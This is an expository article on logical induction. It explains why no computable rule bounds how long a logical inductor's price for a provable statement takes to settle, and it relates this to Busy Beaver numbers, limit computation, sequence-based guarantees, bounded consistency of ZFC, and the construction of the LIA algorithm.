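For any single statement, such as "p prints 37", some program prints its settling time, and a table can hold the settling times of any finite list of statements. But no single program returns a valid day for every provable statement.

The theory also has to be strong enough to describe computations. Imamura notes that the separation problem does not arise in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement of that theory, so a computable waiting rule for it would not lead to a contradiction.

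The result also implies that no computable function bounds the longest waits. For each length n, let W(n) be the last day on which some provable statement of n symbols costs 75 cents or less. W(n) is finite because there are finitely many statements of each length, and each provable one eventually stays above 75 cents. But for any computable function g, W(n) is greater than g(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise g would be a valid bound for all but finitely many lengths, and raising its value at those lengths would make "wait g(n) days for a statement of n symbols" a computable rule of the kind just ruled out.

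So for some provable statements the wait is longer than 10^n days, and for others longer than a tower of n tens. The prices of most provable statements might still settle quickly, and the argument gives no estimate for any particular conjecture.

Some of the statements on which a rule fails are short enough to write down today. The program p needs little more than a program for the inductor and a program for the rule, so if the rule is simple, such as "wait 10^n days", both p and the statement on which the rule fails are fairly short. However, running p to find out which number it prints would take longer than the rule's waiting time.

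### Busy Beaver machines

The best-known example of growth that no program can bound comes from Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of states, and its state and the symbol under its reading head determine what it does next. The *Busy Beaver number* S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that eventually halts when started on a blank tape.

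Tibor Radó introduced S(n), the largest number of steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape, in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. If a program could compute S(n), or any upper bound on it, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each n-state machine for that many steps. Any machine still running after that would never halt. Similarly, with a rule for how long to wait, a price that was still low after the deadline would show that a statement had no proof.

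| States | Longest run before halting, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

Researchers found the first four Busy Beaver values in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). The fifth took about four more decades. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts.

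The sixth value is unknown. The lower bound in the table comes from a machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, and it is still the record in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which lists results up to late 2026. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10^10, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens. Reading the bound from right to left gives three towers. The first has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the first tower's value, and the third has as many tens as the second tower's value.

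The complete description of this machine fits on one line. It halts, so PA proves that it halts, but a proof that wrote out every step would not fit in the universe. Busy Beaver researchers found the record by using mathematical shortcuts to work out what such machines do, without running this one to the end. An inductor might likewise give "this machine halts" a high price long before the run could finish, so S(6) is not an estimate of any inductor's waiting time. But no computable function bounds W(n), and the same is true of S(n).

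Someone watching a price would face this problem with other six-state machines. As of 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 1,303 machines that nobody had proved to halt or to run forever, according to BusyBeaverWiki. One unsolved case, Antihydra, almost certainly never halts, but proving it appears to require progress on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

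Suppose an inductor over PA has priced "Antihydra halts" at about two cents for a billion days. That history is compatible with three outcomes. If Antihydra halts, the statement is provable and its price will eventually rise to $1. If Antihydra never halts and PA can prove it, the price will go to zero. If it never halts but PA can't prove it, the price will settle somewhere between zero and $1.

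### Proof search has the same problem

Even the simplest method, going through every possible proof until one proves the statement, has the same problem, so it is not a defect particular to logical induction. Suppose a program could compute, for each statement, a length L such that the statement, if provable, has a proof of at most L symbols. Checking the finitely many proofs up to that length would then decide whether the statement is provable, but Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. So no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

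The 75-cent argument uses only the facts that a program computes the prices and that the limiting prices of φ and ¬φ add up to $1. Both are true of any computable method with coherent limiting probabilities, including methods not yet invented, so its waiting times will be just as unpredictable for a theory as strong as PA.

Proof search has one advantage in that the user can tell when it has finished, because a proof of φ settles the question. A price of 97 cents does not settle it, since the price may fall back to 60 cents next week even if φ is provable. This matters because people consult the price when there is no proof yet. Once the deductive process has released φ, they can look at the proof and ignore the price.

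### Answers that are right in the end

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied procedures that reach the right answer without ever indicating that it is final. Gold, in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary idea of a decision procedure by letting the procedure change its answer any finite number of times and by not requiring a way to tell whether the current answer is the last. Someone who always believes the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and end up right, but, in Putnam's words, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

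The halting problem, which no algorithm can decide, is easy to solve in this sense. A procedure can run the program, guess "it never stops" while the program is running, and switch to "it stops" if the program stops. The procedure changes its guess at most once, and its final guess is always right. But if the guess is still "it never stops" after ten trillion steps, the user doesn't know whether it will change.

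Putnam also studied procedures that change their answer at most k times on every input, where k is a fixed number. This limit helps only once a procedure has changed its answer k times, because that answer is final. Until then, the next change may come at any time. Similarly, a bound on the number of errors an inductor makes doesn't determine when the next error will come.

A logical inductor's price converges to a number instead of a yes or a no. For provable and refutable statements, reading any price above 50 cents as "yes" and any other price as "no" gives a procedure of Putnam's kind, because the reading is eventually right and stays right. For independent statements this may fail, even though the price converges. If the limit is exactly 50 cents, the price may keep crossing it by smaller and smaller amounts, and the reading would then switch between "yes" and "no" forever.

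Putnam proved that the yes-or-no questions solvable in the limit are exactly those that a computer could answer given a device that solves the halting problem. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits the general result, now called the limit lemma, to the logician Joseph Shoenfield.

A device that solves the halting problem would also make waiting times computable. Given a statement φ and a tolerance ε, we can write a program for each N = 1, 2, 3, and so on that searches for two days after day N on which the prices of φ differ by more than ε, and stops if it finds them. The device determines whether each program ever stops. Because the price converges, we eventually reach an N whose program never stops, and after day N the price is always within ε of its limit. Conversely, the proof of Proposition 5.5.1 uses a waiting rule for PA to solve the halting problem. Finding a rule that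 works at every tolerance is therefore exactly as hard as solving the halting problem.

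## Why guarantees about sequences of statements do not cover a single statement

Garrabrant and colleagues see the main appeal of logical induction as assigning reasonable probabilities to statements before they are proved. Their results about this concern infinite sequences of statements. They guarantee reasonable probabilities for all but finitely many statements in a sequence, but don't identify the exceptions. These guarantees are compatible with the fact that no program can compute how long the probability of a single provable statement will take to converge.

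### How an inductor gets ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program called prg takes a whole number n and, after a very long run, outputs 0, 1 or 2. It does this for every n, but PA can't prove that it always will. PA can still prove each case, "prg(1) is 0, 1 or 2", "prg(2) is 0, 1 or 2" and so on, by reproducing the run of prg on that input. These statements are easy to write down, because writing "prg(50)" doesn't require running prg on 50. A sequence of statements is *efficiently computable* if some program produces its nth statement in time polynomial in n, so this sequence is efficiently computable however slow prg is.

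The *provability induction* theorem covers every efficiently computable sequence of provable statements. The price of the nth statement, φ_n, on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For a sequence of refutable statements, it approaches $0. Suppose the deductive process releases the nth statement about a program prg on day 10^n. If the inductor has learned the pattern by day 50, the 50th statement costs nearly $1 that day, although its proof won't appear until day 10^50.

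The proof uses a trader that considers only φ_n on day n. If a share of φ_n costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys one and then waits for the deductive process to release φ_n before buying again. Each purchase earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at stake. If φ_n cost less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader would make infinitely many purchases and exploit the market. The same argument works for any other threshold below a dollar.

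A polynomial-time trader may not have time to check everything the deductive process has released. The trader in the full proof therefore runs this check for only a limited number of steps each day, and treats a share as unproved until the check succeeds. This delays its purchases but never stops them permanently.

The trader makes money very slowly. If the nth release is on day 10^n, the trader might buy the first statement on day 1 and get its dollar on day 10. It could then buy the tenth statement, which pays off on day ten billion. Its third purchase would pay off on day 10^10,000,000,000. If every share had cost just under 90 cents, the trader would have earned about 30 cents by then. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed the trader to make the proof easy, and that a cleverer one would exploit the market faster.

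An inductor assigns the right probabilities to a sequence of statements *in a timely manner* if, for every tolerance ε, there is a day N such that on every later day n the price of the nth statement, φ_n, is within ε of the right value. In a spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day, this definition concerns only the diagonal cells, which hold the price of statement n on day n.

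The guarantee applies to more than one diagonal. The even-numbered statements form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so the inductor eventually prices at least two statements a day correctly. Statements 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on form another such sequence, so for large enough n the inductor prices statement n² correctly on day n. But the threshold N beyond which the prices are correct depends on the sequence.

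The *persistence of knowledge* theorem says that, for a sequence of provable statements and any tolerance, there is a position after which the price of φ_n stays within the tolerance of $1 on day n and on every later day. The settling time of such a statement is therefore less than n.

This may fail for finitely many statements in each sequence, and we can't tell from the theorem which ones, so despite the resemblance it isn't the kind of waiting rule that no program can provide.

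### Statements whose truth looks random

Many sequences mix provable and refutable statements in a way that no fast program seems able to predict. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the nth statement is "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has too many digits to write down. Each statement is provable or refutable, but from the fourth on, nobody can expect to compute the digit, so a sensible price for the statement in the meantime is 10 cents.

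The theorem on *learning pseudorandom frequencies* gives conditions under which an inductor reaches this price. A sequence of provable and refutable statements is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if the proportion of provable ones tends to 10%, both overall and within every infinite selection that a polynomial-time trader could make. This includes selections based on the market's prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents. Nobody has proved that the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, so the example depends on that assumption.

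To see why the theorem holds, suppose the market price is only 7 cents. A trader that buys one share in each of 100 such statements pays $7, and about ten of the shares pay a dollar each, for a profit of about $3. The trader in the proof spreads out its purchases so that it never holds more than one unresolved share in total, which limits its possible loss.

The *preemptive learning* theorem doesn't require the digits to be pseudorandom. Suppose each statement costs 4 cents on day n but later rises to 10 cents, long before anyone knows the digit. A trader can buy at 4 cents and sell at 10 without ever finding out what the digit is. An inductor therefore can't keep putting off a price that it will reach anyway. In symbols,

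lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)),

where both lower limits are taken as n grows. The left side is the lowest level to which the day-n prices keep returning. On the right, the highest price that each statement reaches on day n or later replaces its day-n price. Neither side would change if someone altered the first million terms.

After an inductor has learned the right frequency, its price for a statement about a single digit is still far from final. If the Ack(10,10)th digit of π is a 7, the price of the statement that it is a 7 must eventually go to $1. Until then, 10 cents is a sensible estimate, but it is 90 cents below the limit. With a tolerance of 5 cents, every day at that price counts as an error.

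### From a sequence to one statement

Someone making a decision often needs the probability of one particular statement by a certain time. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses such a case to introduce logical induction. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with a limited budget either finds the proof in time or doesn't. The survey presents a logical inductor's prices as one answer to what probability an agent should give a statement it has neither proved nor refuted.

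It is tempting to apply the results about sequences directly to such a statement φ:

1. φ belongs to an efficiently computable sequence of provable statements.
2. A logical inductor learns to give such statements high prices before their proofs arrive.
3. So the inductor will soon give φ a high price.

Some of the wording in the 2016 paper encourages this reading. According to its summary of provability induction, the inductor "will learn to start believing φ_n by day n at the latest". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, repeats the sentence. Its closing discussion adds that the properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, and that the asymptotic ones hold "with poor convergence bounds".

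The argument fails because step 2 holds only after day N. If φ is the seventh statement in its sequence and N is a billion, provability induction guarantees nothing about the price of φ on day 7. We know only that the price will eventually approach $1, which we knew without the sequence. The 2016 paper states that the definition of "timely manner" sets no limit on N and that convergence may take a very long time.

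Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy begins to trust the later ones, even those whose proofs are far beyond him. But he has no such reason to trust the formulas in Ramanujan's first letter, which arrived before he had checked any.

If the argument worked, it would work for every provable statement. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), a forerunner of logical induction, points out that the constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … is easy to compute, since a program can ignore n and print φ every time. For this sequence, N is a day after which the price of φ always differs from $1 by no more than the tolerance. So no program can compute N for every efficiently computable sequence of provable statements, because it would give us a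 waiting rule, and no waiting rule is computable.

There is also no single N that works for all sequences, at least in LIA. On any given day, LIA gives a price of zero to all but finitely many statements. Infinitely many provable statements therefore still have a price of zero on day one trillion, and LIA has not yet learned the constant sequence that repeats any one of them.

Even without this gap, the argument would have little practical use. To know that an open conjecture belongs to a sequence of provable statements, we would have to know that the conjecture is provable, and then we wouldn't need its price.

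### A price of zero for 10^100 days

We can also build a logical inductor that misprices a given statement for as many days as we choose. By the *closure theorem*, a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices to any values on any finite number of days.

Suppose an inductor has learned the pattern in prg by day 5. From then on, it prices the nth statement to within 2 cents of the correct value on day n and every day after. Now suppose we change only its price for "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2", setting it to zero for the first 10^100 days. This is easy to program, because the new procedure only has to check the day and the statement, then either post a zero or copy the old price.

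The new procedure is still a logical inductor, so all the theorems above apply to it. Since the seventh statement has a price of zero on day 7, N must rise from 5 to 7, but no further, because no other price has changed. This is a tiny change in N, even though the seventh statement's price is wrong by a full dollar for 10^100 days. If the deductive process releases the nth statement on day 10^n, the proof of the seventh arrives on day ten million, and its price stays at zero for almost 10^100 days after that.

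Someone who tested this inductor on a thousand later statements about prg would find that each had a good price on the right day, but would be wrong to conclude that the price of the seventh statement was good too.

Listing the statement later in the sequence doesn't help. If we put other provable statements in front of it and move it to position one million, it still has probability 0 on day one million, so N for the new sequence is at least one million. Likewise, moving it to any position k up to 10^100 makes N at least k.

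Garrabrant and colleagues prove the closure theorem by turning a trader that exploits one of the two markets into a trader that exploits the other. A trader's orders may depend on old prices, so a change on day 7 could affect what it buys on day 10,000. The new trader therefore carries a copy of the prices that the original trader saw on the changed days, and uses them in place of its own market's prices for those days. After the last changed day, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices. Their profits can then differ only by a bounded amount, from trades on finitely many days, so if one profit is unbounded, the other is too.

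The criterion allows this error because the profit from it is finite, which is also why it allows "1+1=2" to cost 50 cents until day 999,999. Even a trader that takes n² free shares of "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n ends up with about 3 × 10^299 dollars, which is still finite.

By contrast, if an inductor never learned the pattern in prg, a trader could keep making 10 cents per statement forever. Its profit would be unbounded even though each error is small. The criterion therefore rules out a small error that recurs on infinitely many statements, but it allows a huge error on one statement if that error eventually ends.

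A tighter guarantee for one statement has to come from a particular algorithm, such as LIA, whose construction limits how much each trader can win. The closure theorem also makes the criterion awkward to use as a norm for finite reasoners, since the criterion allows any prices over finitely many days.

### One statement in many sequences

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the statement "prg(32) = 17", where prg is now some other slow program. It belongs to the sequence of statements "prg(n) = 17", to the sequence "prg(32) = n" and to many more. Suppose that prg outputs 17 on every power of two, and on about 30% of all other inputs in no detectable pattern. Since 32 is a power of two, the statement is provable. In this invented case, three sequences that contain it suggest very different prices:

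| Sequence | Position of "prg(32) = 17" | Price of most later statements |
|---|---|---|
| "prg(n) = 17" | 32 | about 30 cents |
| "prg(32) = n" | 17 | near zero |
| "prg(2^n) = 17" | 5 | near $1 |

The later statements in the second sequence are cheap because prg(32) has only one value, so every statement but one is refutable.

The two sequences do not conflict for large n. A fast program can pick out the powers of two, so the full sequence "prg(n) = 17" is not pseudorandom with frequency 30%. For large n, "prg(2^n) = 17" must cost nearly a dollar, even though it also belongs to the first sequence. A narrower pattern overrides a broader one if a polynomial-time trader can identify the narrower one.

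But the statement about 32 comes early in all three sequences. The theorems don't determine which patterns the inductor has learned by day 5, day 17 or day 32, so its price on any of those days could be 30 cents, almost nothing or almost a dollar.

Statisticians face a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and the rates alone don't determine which rate to use for this person. The inductor has a right answer in the long run, but it may not reach that answer for an early statement until later.

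### Why the results concern sequences

A logical inductor assigns a probability to each statement every day, but the guarantees about how good those probabilities are before a proof arrives apply only to sequences of statements. A reader of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, an introduction to an earlier approach, asked whether that approach assigned probabilities only to infinite sequences and not to their individual elements.

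In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues explain why it is not enough to guarantee only the limit of each statement's probability. A procedure could meet that guarantee while giving a provable statement arbitrary probabilities until it found the proof, and probability 1 from then on. If the statement predicts the output of a long computation, the procedure might not give it a sensible probability until it had run the computation, which defeats the purpose of predicting the output. A requirement on sequences excludes this behavior for all but finitely many statements in each sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as a uniform bound past which all quickly identifiable theorems receive high probabilities, but they prove only a separate bound for each sequence.

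Garrabrant and colleagues give a further reason in their discussion of *calibration*. Prices are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements priced at 80 cents turn out to be true. They imagine groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 statements, and so on. Each group has its own remote digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for each statement. But if the statements in the group of 1,000 are true, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and the prices look badly calibrated.

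One could instead check each statement's probability given the truth or falsity of all the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because we usually want to know a statement's unconditional probability., Calculating that would mean combining conditional probabilities for all 2^(n−1) ways the n − 1 earlier statements could turn out, and if each were slightly wrong, the answer could be useless. So they also care about the single statement, and they use sequences to show that its probability is reasonable in relation to the probabilities of similar statements.

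They argue that the many sequences containing "prg(32) = 17" will together lead the inductor to reasonable beliefs about prg, "hopefully" before it has the resources to run prg on 32.

For the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true for each n, so the sum of their prices on day n must approach $1. Otherwise a trader could profit by trading all three together, as with a statement and its negation. When news about a related program raises one of the prices, the other two have to fall. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a larger case with groups of seven statements in which exactly three are true. The inductor learns to keep the seven prices adding up to about $3 while other evidence moves each of them up or down.

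Traders have many ways to profit from a bad price on a statement that belongs to many such groups, and they can profit again every day until the price improves. But the closure theorem applies to all the related statements at once, so someone could set the prices of "prg(7) = 0", "prg(7) = 1" and "prg(7) = 2" to zero for 10^100 days and the market would still be a logical inductor. This is true even though a trader that bought one share of each every day would make 10^100 dollars.

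## What can be learned about an undecidable statement in finite time

A theory may settle weaker versions of a statement that is independent of it. For example, "No proof from PA ends in a contradiction" is independent of PA, but "No proof from PA of at most a million symbols ends in a contradiction" is provable in PA if it is true, because there are only finitely many such proofs and PA can reproduce a check of them all. The second statement is a *bounded version* of the first. A logical inductor's prices for bounded versions approach the truth, even when the bound grows so fast that nobody could carry out the check.

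### A machine that searches set theory for a contradiction

ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the standard list of axioms for modern mathematics. It is stronger than PA and proves that PA is consistent. Let Z be a Turing machine that goes through the proofs from ZFC one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, Z runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZFC can't prove that Z does.

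A machine whose behavior ZFC can't settle can be surprisingly small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented one with 7,910 states. It tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that the statement is independent. Later machines search directly for contradictions instead. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until 11 October 2026, when the first of four new machines in ten days beat it. The smallest now known has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and used the AI model Claude to formalize the result in the proof checker Rocq. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states or fewer are enough.

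Some of these machines leave out axioms to save states. The 432-state machine searches a theory without the axiom of choice or the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. In notes by Busy Beaver researchers Ligocki and House, House explains why the machine still halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. One can reinterpret every statement of ZFC as a statement about a restricted class of sets, and the weaker theory proves that the missing axioms hold within that class. Any proof of a contradiction in ZFC therefore translates into a longer one in the weaker theory.

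From here on, Z is the 215-state machine. If ZFC is consistent, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "Z halts" above zero for an inductor over ZFC. The Occam bounds give a minimum that depends on the length of the machine's shortest description. Z has 430 instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each takes about 10 bits, so the full description takes about 4,200 bits, and the guaranteed minimum is roughly 10^−1,260 times a constant. For the 7,910-state machine, the same calculation gives about 10^−71,000. The actual limit could be far higher in both cases.

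### Prices that do approach the truth

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about bounded versions. In each theorem, f can be any computable function, such as 10^n or the Ackermann function Ack(n,n).

- *Belief in finitistic consistency*: for an inductor over a theory Γ, the price on day n of "Γ has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1.
- *Belief in the consistency of a stronger theory*: the same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one that proves Γ consistent.
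- *Learning not to anticipate halting*: if a machine never halts, the price on day n of "this machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero.

All three follow from provability induction. If ZFC is consistent, running Z for Ack(n,n) steps shows that it does not halt in that time. This calculation is finite, so ZFC can reproduce it and refute the statement "Z halts within Ack(n,n) steps". These statements are quick to write down, so they form an efficiently computable sequence of refutable statements, and the price of the nth statement on day n must go to zero as n grows.

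The theorem about stronger theories holds because a proof from ZFC is a string of symbols. PA lacks the axioms of ZFC, but it can express the rules for checking such strings and check any finite number of them. So an inductor over PA also learns to expect that Z won't halt within f(n) steps.

If f(n) were n, an inductor with enough time each day could run Z for n steps and see whether it halts. The theorems are more interesting when f grows too fast for that. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a function that tries a new method of finding a contradiction in PA on each input n. The inductor eventually learns to expect, by day n, that the nth attempt will fail, however long that attempt would take.

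These theorems give no date either. Like provability induction, they guarantee good prices only after some unspecified day N.

### Halting after a non-standard number of steps

The price of "Z halts" and the prices of its bounded versions might develop like this, in an invented example:

| Day n | Price of "Z halts" | Price of "Z halts within 10^n steps" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 cents | 24 cents |
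| 1,000 | 12 cents | 3 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 6 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Limit | 5 cents | 0 |

The two limits seem to contradict each other. If Z halts, it does so within 10^n steps for any large enough n. If a light bulb has a 5% chance of ever failing, its chance of failing within n years rises toward 5% as n grows. We might expect the last column to rise toward 5 cents in the same way.

"Z halts", like "PA is inconsistent", can be true in a non-standard model without being true in reality. In such a model of ZFC, Z halts after a non-standard number of steps. This number is larger than every ordinary number, including Ack(10,10), so "Z halts within Ack(10,10) steps" is still false in that model.

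So if ZFC is consistent, each statement with an ordinary bound is false in every model, while "Z halts" is true in some models and false in others. The 5 cents in the example is the weight of the models where "Z halts" is true.

Dividing the last column by the middle one gives the probability that Z halts within 10^n steps if it halts at all. This probability falls from 80% on day 10 to 25% on day 1,000 and under 2% on day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a statement consistent with its theory gives a logical inductor over that theory with the statement added as an axiom. So even an inductor that has "Z halts" as an axiom learns to assign a low probability to Z halting within any computable number of steps.

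Let K be the value of the Busy Beaver number S(215), the longest run of any 215-state machine that halts. If Z is still running after K steps, it will never halt, so "Z halts" and "Z halts within K steps" are either both true or both false. Yet the price of "Z halts within K steps" goes to zero, since K is a fixed whole number, while the price of "Z halts" does not. ZFC can't prove that K equals S(215), the fact that shows the two statements are equivalent. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that if an n-state machine halts exactly when some theory is inconsistent, then PA together with the true value of the nth Busy Beaver number can prove that theory consistent.

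### Presuming consistency until someone finds a contradiction

A much simpler rule, presuming that every theory is consistent until a contradiction is found, also satisfies the two theorems about consistency. Applied to Z, it assigns probability zero to "Z halts within f(n) steps" unless Z has already halted. If ZFC is consistent, this rule is right about all these statements from day 1, so on Z alone it does better than a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the two theorems on their own are "unimpressive".

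They reply that a reasoner following the simple rule keeps trusting inconsistent theories for far too long. The slow program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Let the nth theory be PA with the extra axiom "prg(n) = 3". Every such theory is inconsistent, because PA can reproduce the run of prg on n and refute the axiom. Suppose the contradiction in the nth theory turns up only on day 10^n, when the run is complete. The reasoner then trusts the 50th theory until day 10^50.

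If every theory in an efficiently computable sequence is inconsistent, a logical inductor learns this pattern. The theorem on *disbelief in inconsistent theories* guarantees that the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows. Provability induction applies again, because each of these statements can be proved by exhibiting a contradiction, which is a finite calculation. If the inductor has learned the pattern by day 50, its price that day for "the 50th theory is inconsistent" is close to $1.

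A rule that presumes every theory is inconsistent would do equally well on this list, but it would get ZFC wrong. The hard part is handling both consistent and inconsistent theories. On a list that mixes them, the theorem helps only if a fast method can pick out inconsistent ones. The theorem also gives little information about any single theory. If the shortest contradiction in ZFC had 10^100 symbols, an inductor might keep treating ZFC as consistent for as long as the simple rule would.

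### Decisions that need only the bounded version

Garrabrant and colleagues also consider the objection that finitistic consistency changes the question from whether the axioms are consistent to one about computations that search for a contradiction. They call this "precisely correct". How much the change matters depends on what the reasoner has to decide.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to keep a server running for another year in case Z halts. The relevant price is that of the bounded version, "Z halts within n steps", where n is the number of steps the server can complete in a year. The 5-cent price of "Z halts" is no reason to wait, because it comes from models in which Z halts after a non-standard number of steps, which no server will reach. A bet on whether Z will halt by the end of the century is also a bet on a bounded version.

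Relying on a theorem often requires only bounded consistency too. Suppose an engineer has a proof from ZFC that a control program never crashes, but the program crashes after a million steps. Writing out the run in ZFC gives a proof that the program crashes. Together, the two proofs form a contradiction about as long as the engineer's proof plus the written-out run. So if ZFC has no contradiction that short, the program can't crash within a million steps. If the program will run for at most 10^20 steps, the engineer needs ZFC to have no contradiction up to a larger bound, but still doesn't need it to be fully consistent.

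A mathematician considering "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom can't replace it with the bounded versions. If ZFC is consistent, it already proves each of them, so only the general statement would add new theorems.

Other statements have no comparable bounded version. Checking the twin prime conjecture for all numbers up to 10^n means finding a larger pair of twin primes for each, and the conjecture includes no limit on how far to search. Adding a limit would produce a different claim, which could be false even if the conjecture is true. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and it is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. No program could find a counterexample to it, however long it ran, so there is no series of finite checks whose results an inductor could learn to predict.

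### Programs that have already run for a long time

Garrabrant and colleagues cite other formal support for the intuition that one should stop expecting a long-running program to halt. *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) derives a computable deadline, but it applies to a program and a running time drawn at random, not to a particular machine such as Z.

Suppose a program of N bits is chosen at random, along with a time from a postulated computable probability distribution. For any k, one can then compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of halting later. For k = 20, that probability is less than one in a million.

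This result depends mostly on the postulated distribution. The proof picks T late enough that all later times have a total probability below 2^−k, whatever the programs do. For one distribution that Calude and Stay construct, T is only k steps plus a constant. This can't mean that almost every program still running at that point will run forever. In their example, a toy machine has eight possible programs. Six are still running after step 5, and four of those halt later. Finding the proportion that halt later for all programs of a given length would require knowing when the last of them halts, which no program can compute in general.

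Another of their results does not require postulating a distribution. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a description not much longer than N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short, so a program that has run long enough can halt only at one of the rare times that do. It might halt after exactly 10^10,000 steps, but not after a typical 10,000-digit number of steps. A program needs only one such time to halt, however, so their rarity does not by itself make halting unlikely. Later work by Calude and Dumitrescu uses running times to define computable probability distributions over halting programs.

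The wait before this result applies is also far too long to be useful, at more than 2^(2N) steps for an N-bit program. Calude and Stay report that a program to test Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits, which implies a wait of over 10^2,000 steps. For Z, which takes about 4,200 bits, the wait would be over 10^2,500 steps.

These figures also depend on the choice of universal machine, the general-purpose computer that runs the programs. One could build a machine that starts testing Goldbach's conjecture when given a single bit. The program would then be one bit long and the wait very short, but nobody would have learned anything about the conjecture. Calude and Stay therefore recommend an "honest" machine, one that counts neither too much nor too little for each step of a computation.

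## How many errors the published algorithm can make

The logical induction criterion allows the price of a single statement to be wrong for any finite length of time. LIA, the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, is more tightly constrained because it limits how much money each trader can ever make. If a trader gains at least a cent from every error of a certain kind, the number of those errors can't exceed the trader's limit in cents. Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate any error counts, but one can derive several from their construction.

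### The three parts of LIA

Every day, LIA combines all the traders it has admitted so far into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. It does this with three subroutines, TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker.

*TradingFirm* works from a list of traders, each specified by a program and a polynomial, such as 5n³ + 2. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and outputs a valid set of orders, TradingFirm uses them. Otherwise, the trader places no orders that day. The list includes every polynomial-time trader, along with many useless ones. The trader in place k joins on day k, so TradingFirm runs only finitely many programs on any day.

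Nobody knows in advance how much a given trader must be able to lose before its strategy pays off. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The copy of the third trader with a $2 budget, for example, has a weight of 1/32, so when that copy orders 32 shares, the firm orders one share on its behalf. All the weights together add up to 1. (The endless series of budgets causes no trouble. Above some computable amount, no budget is small enough to matter yet, and all the remaining copies place the same orders.)

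*Budgeter* keeps the copy with budget b from losing more than b dollars. Each day it values the trader's past trades in every possible world. If they have ever amounted to a loss of b dollars or more in a world that was possible at the time, the copy stops trading for good. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the day's order as far as necessary to keep the loss within b dollars in every possible world.

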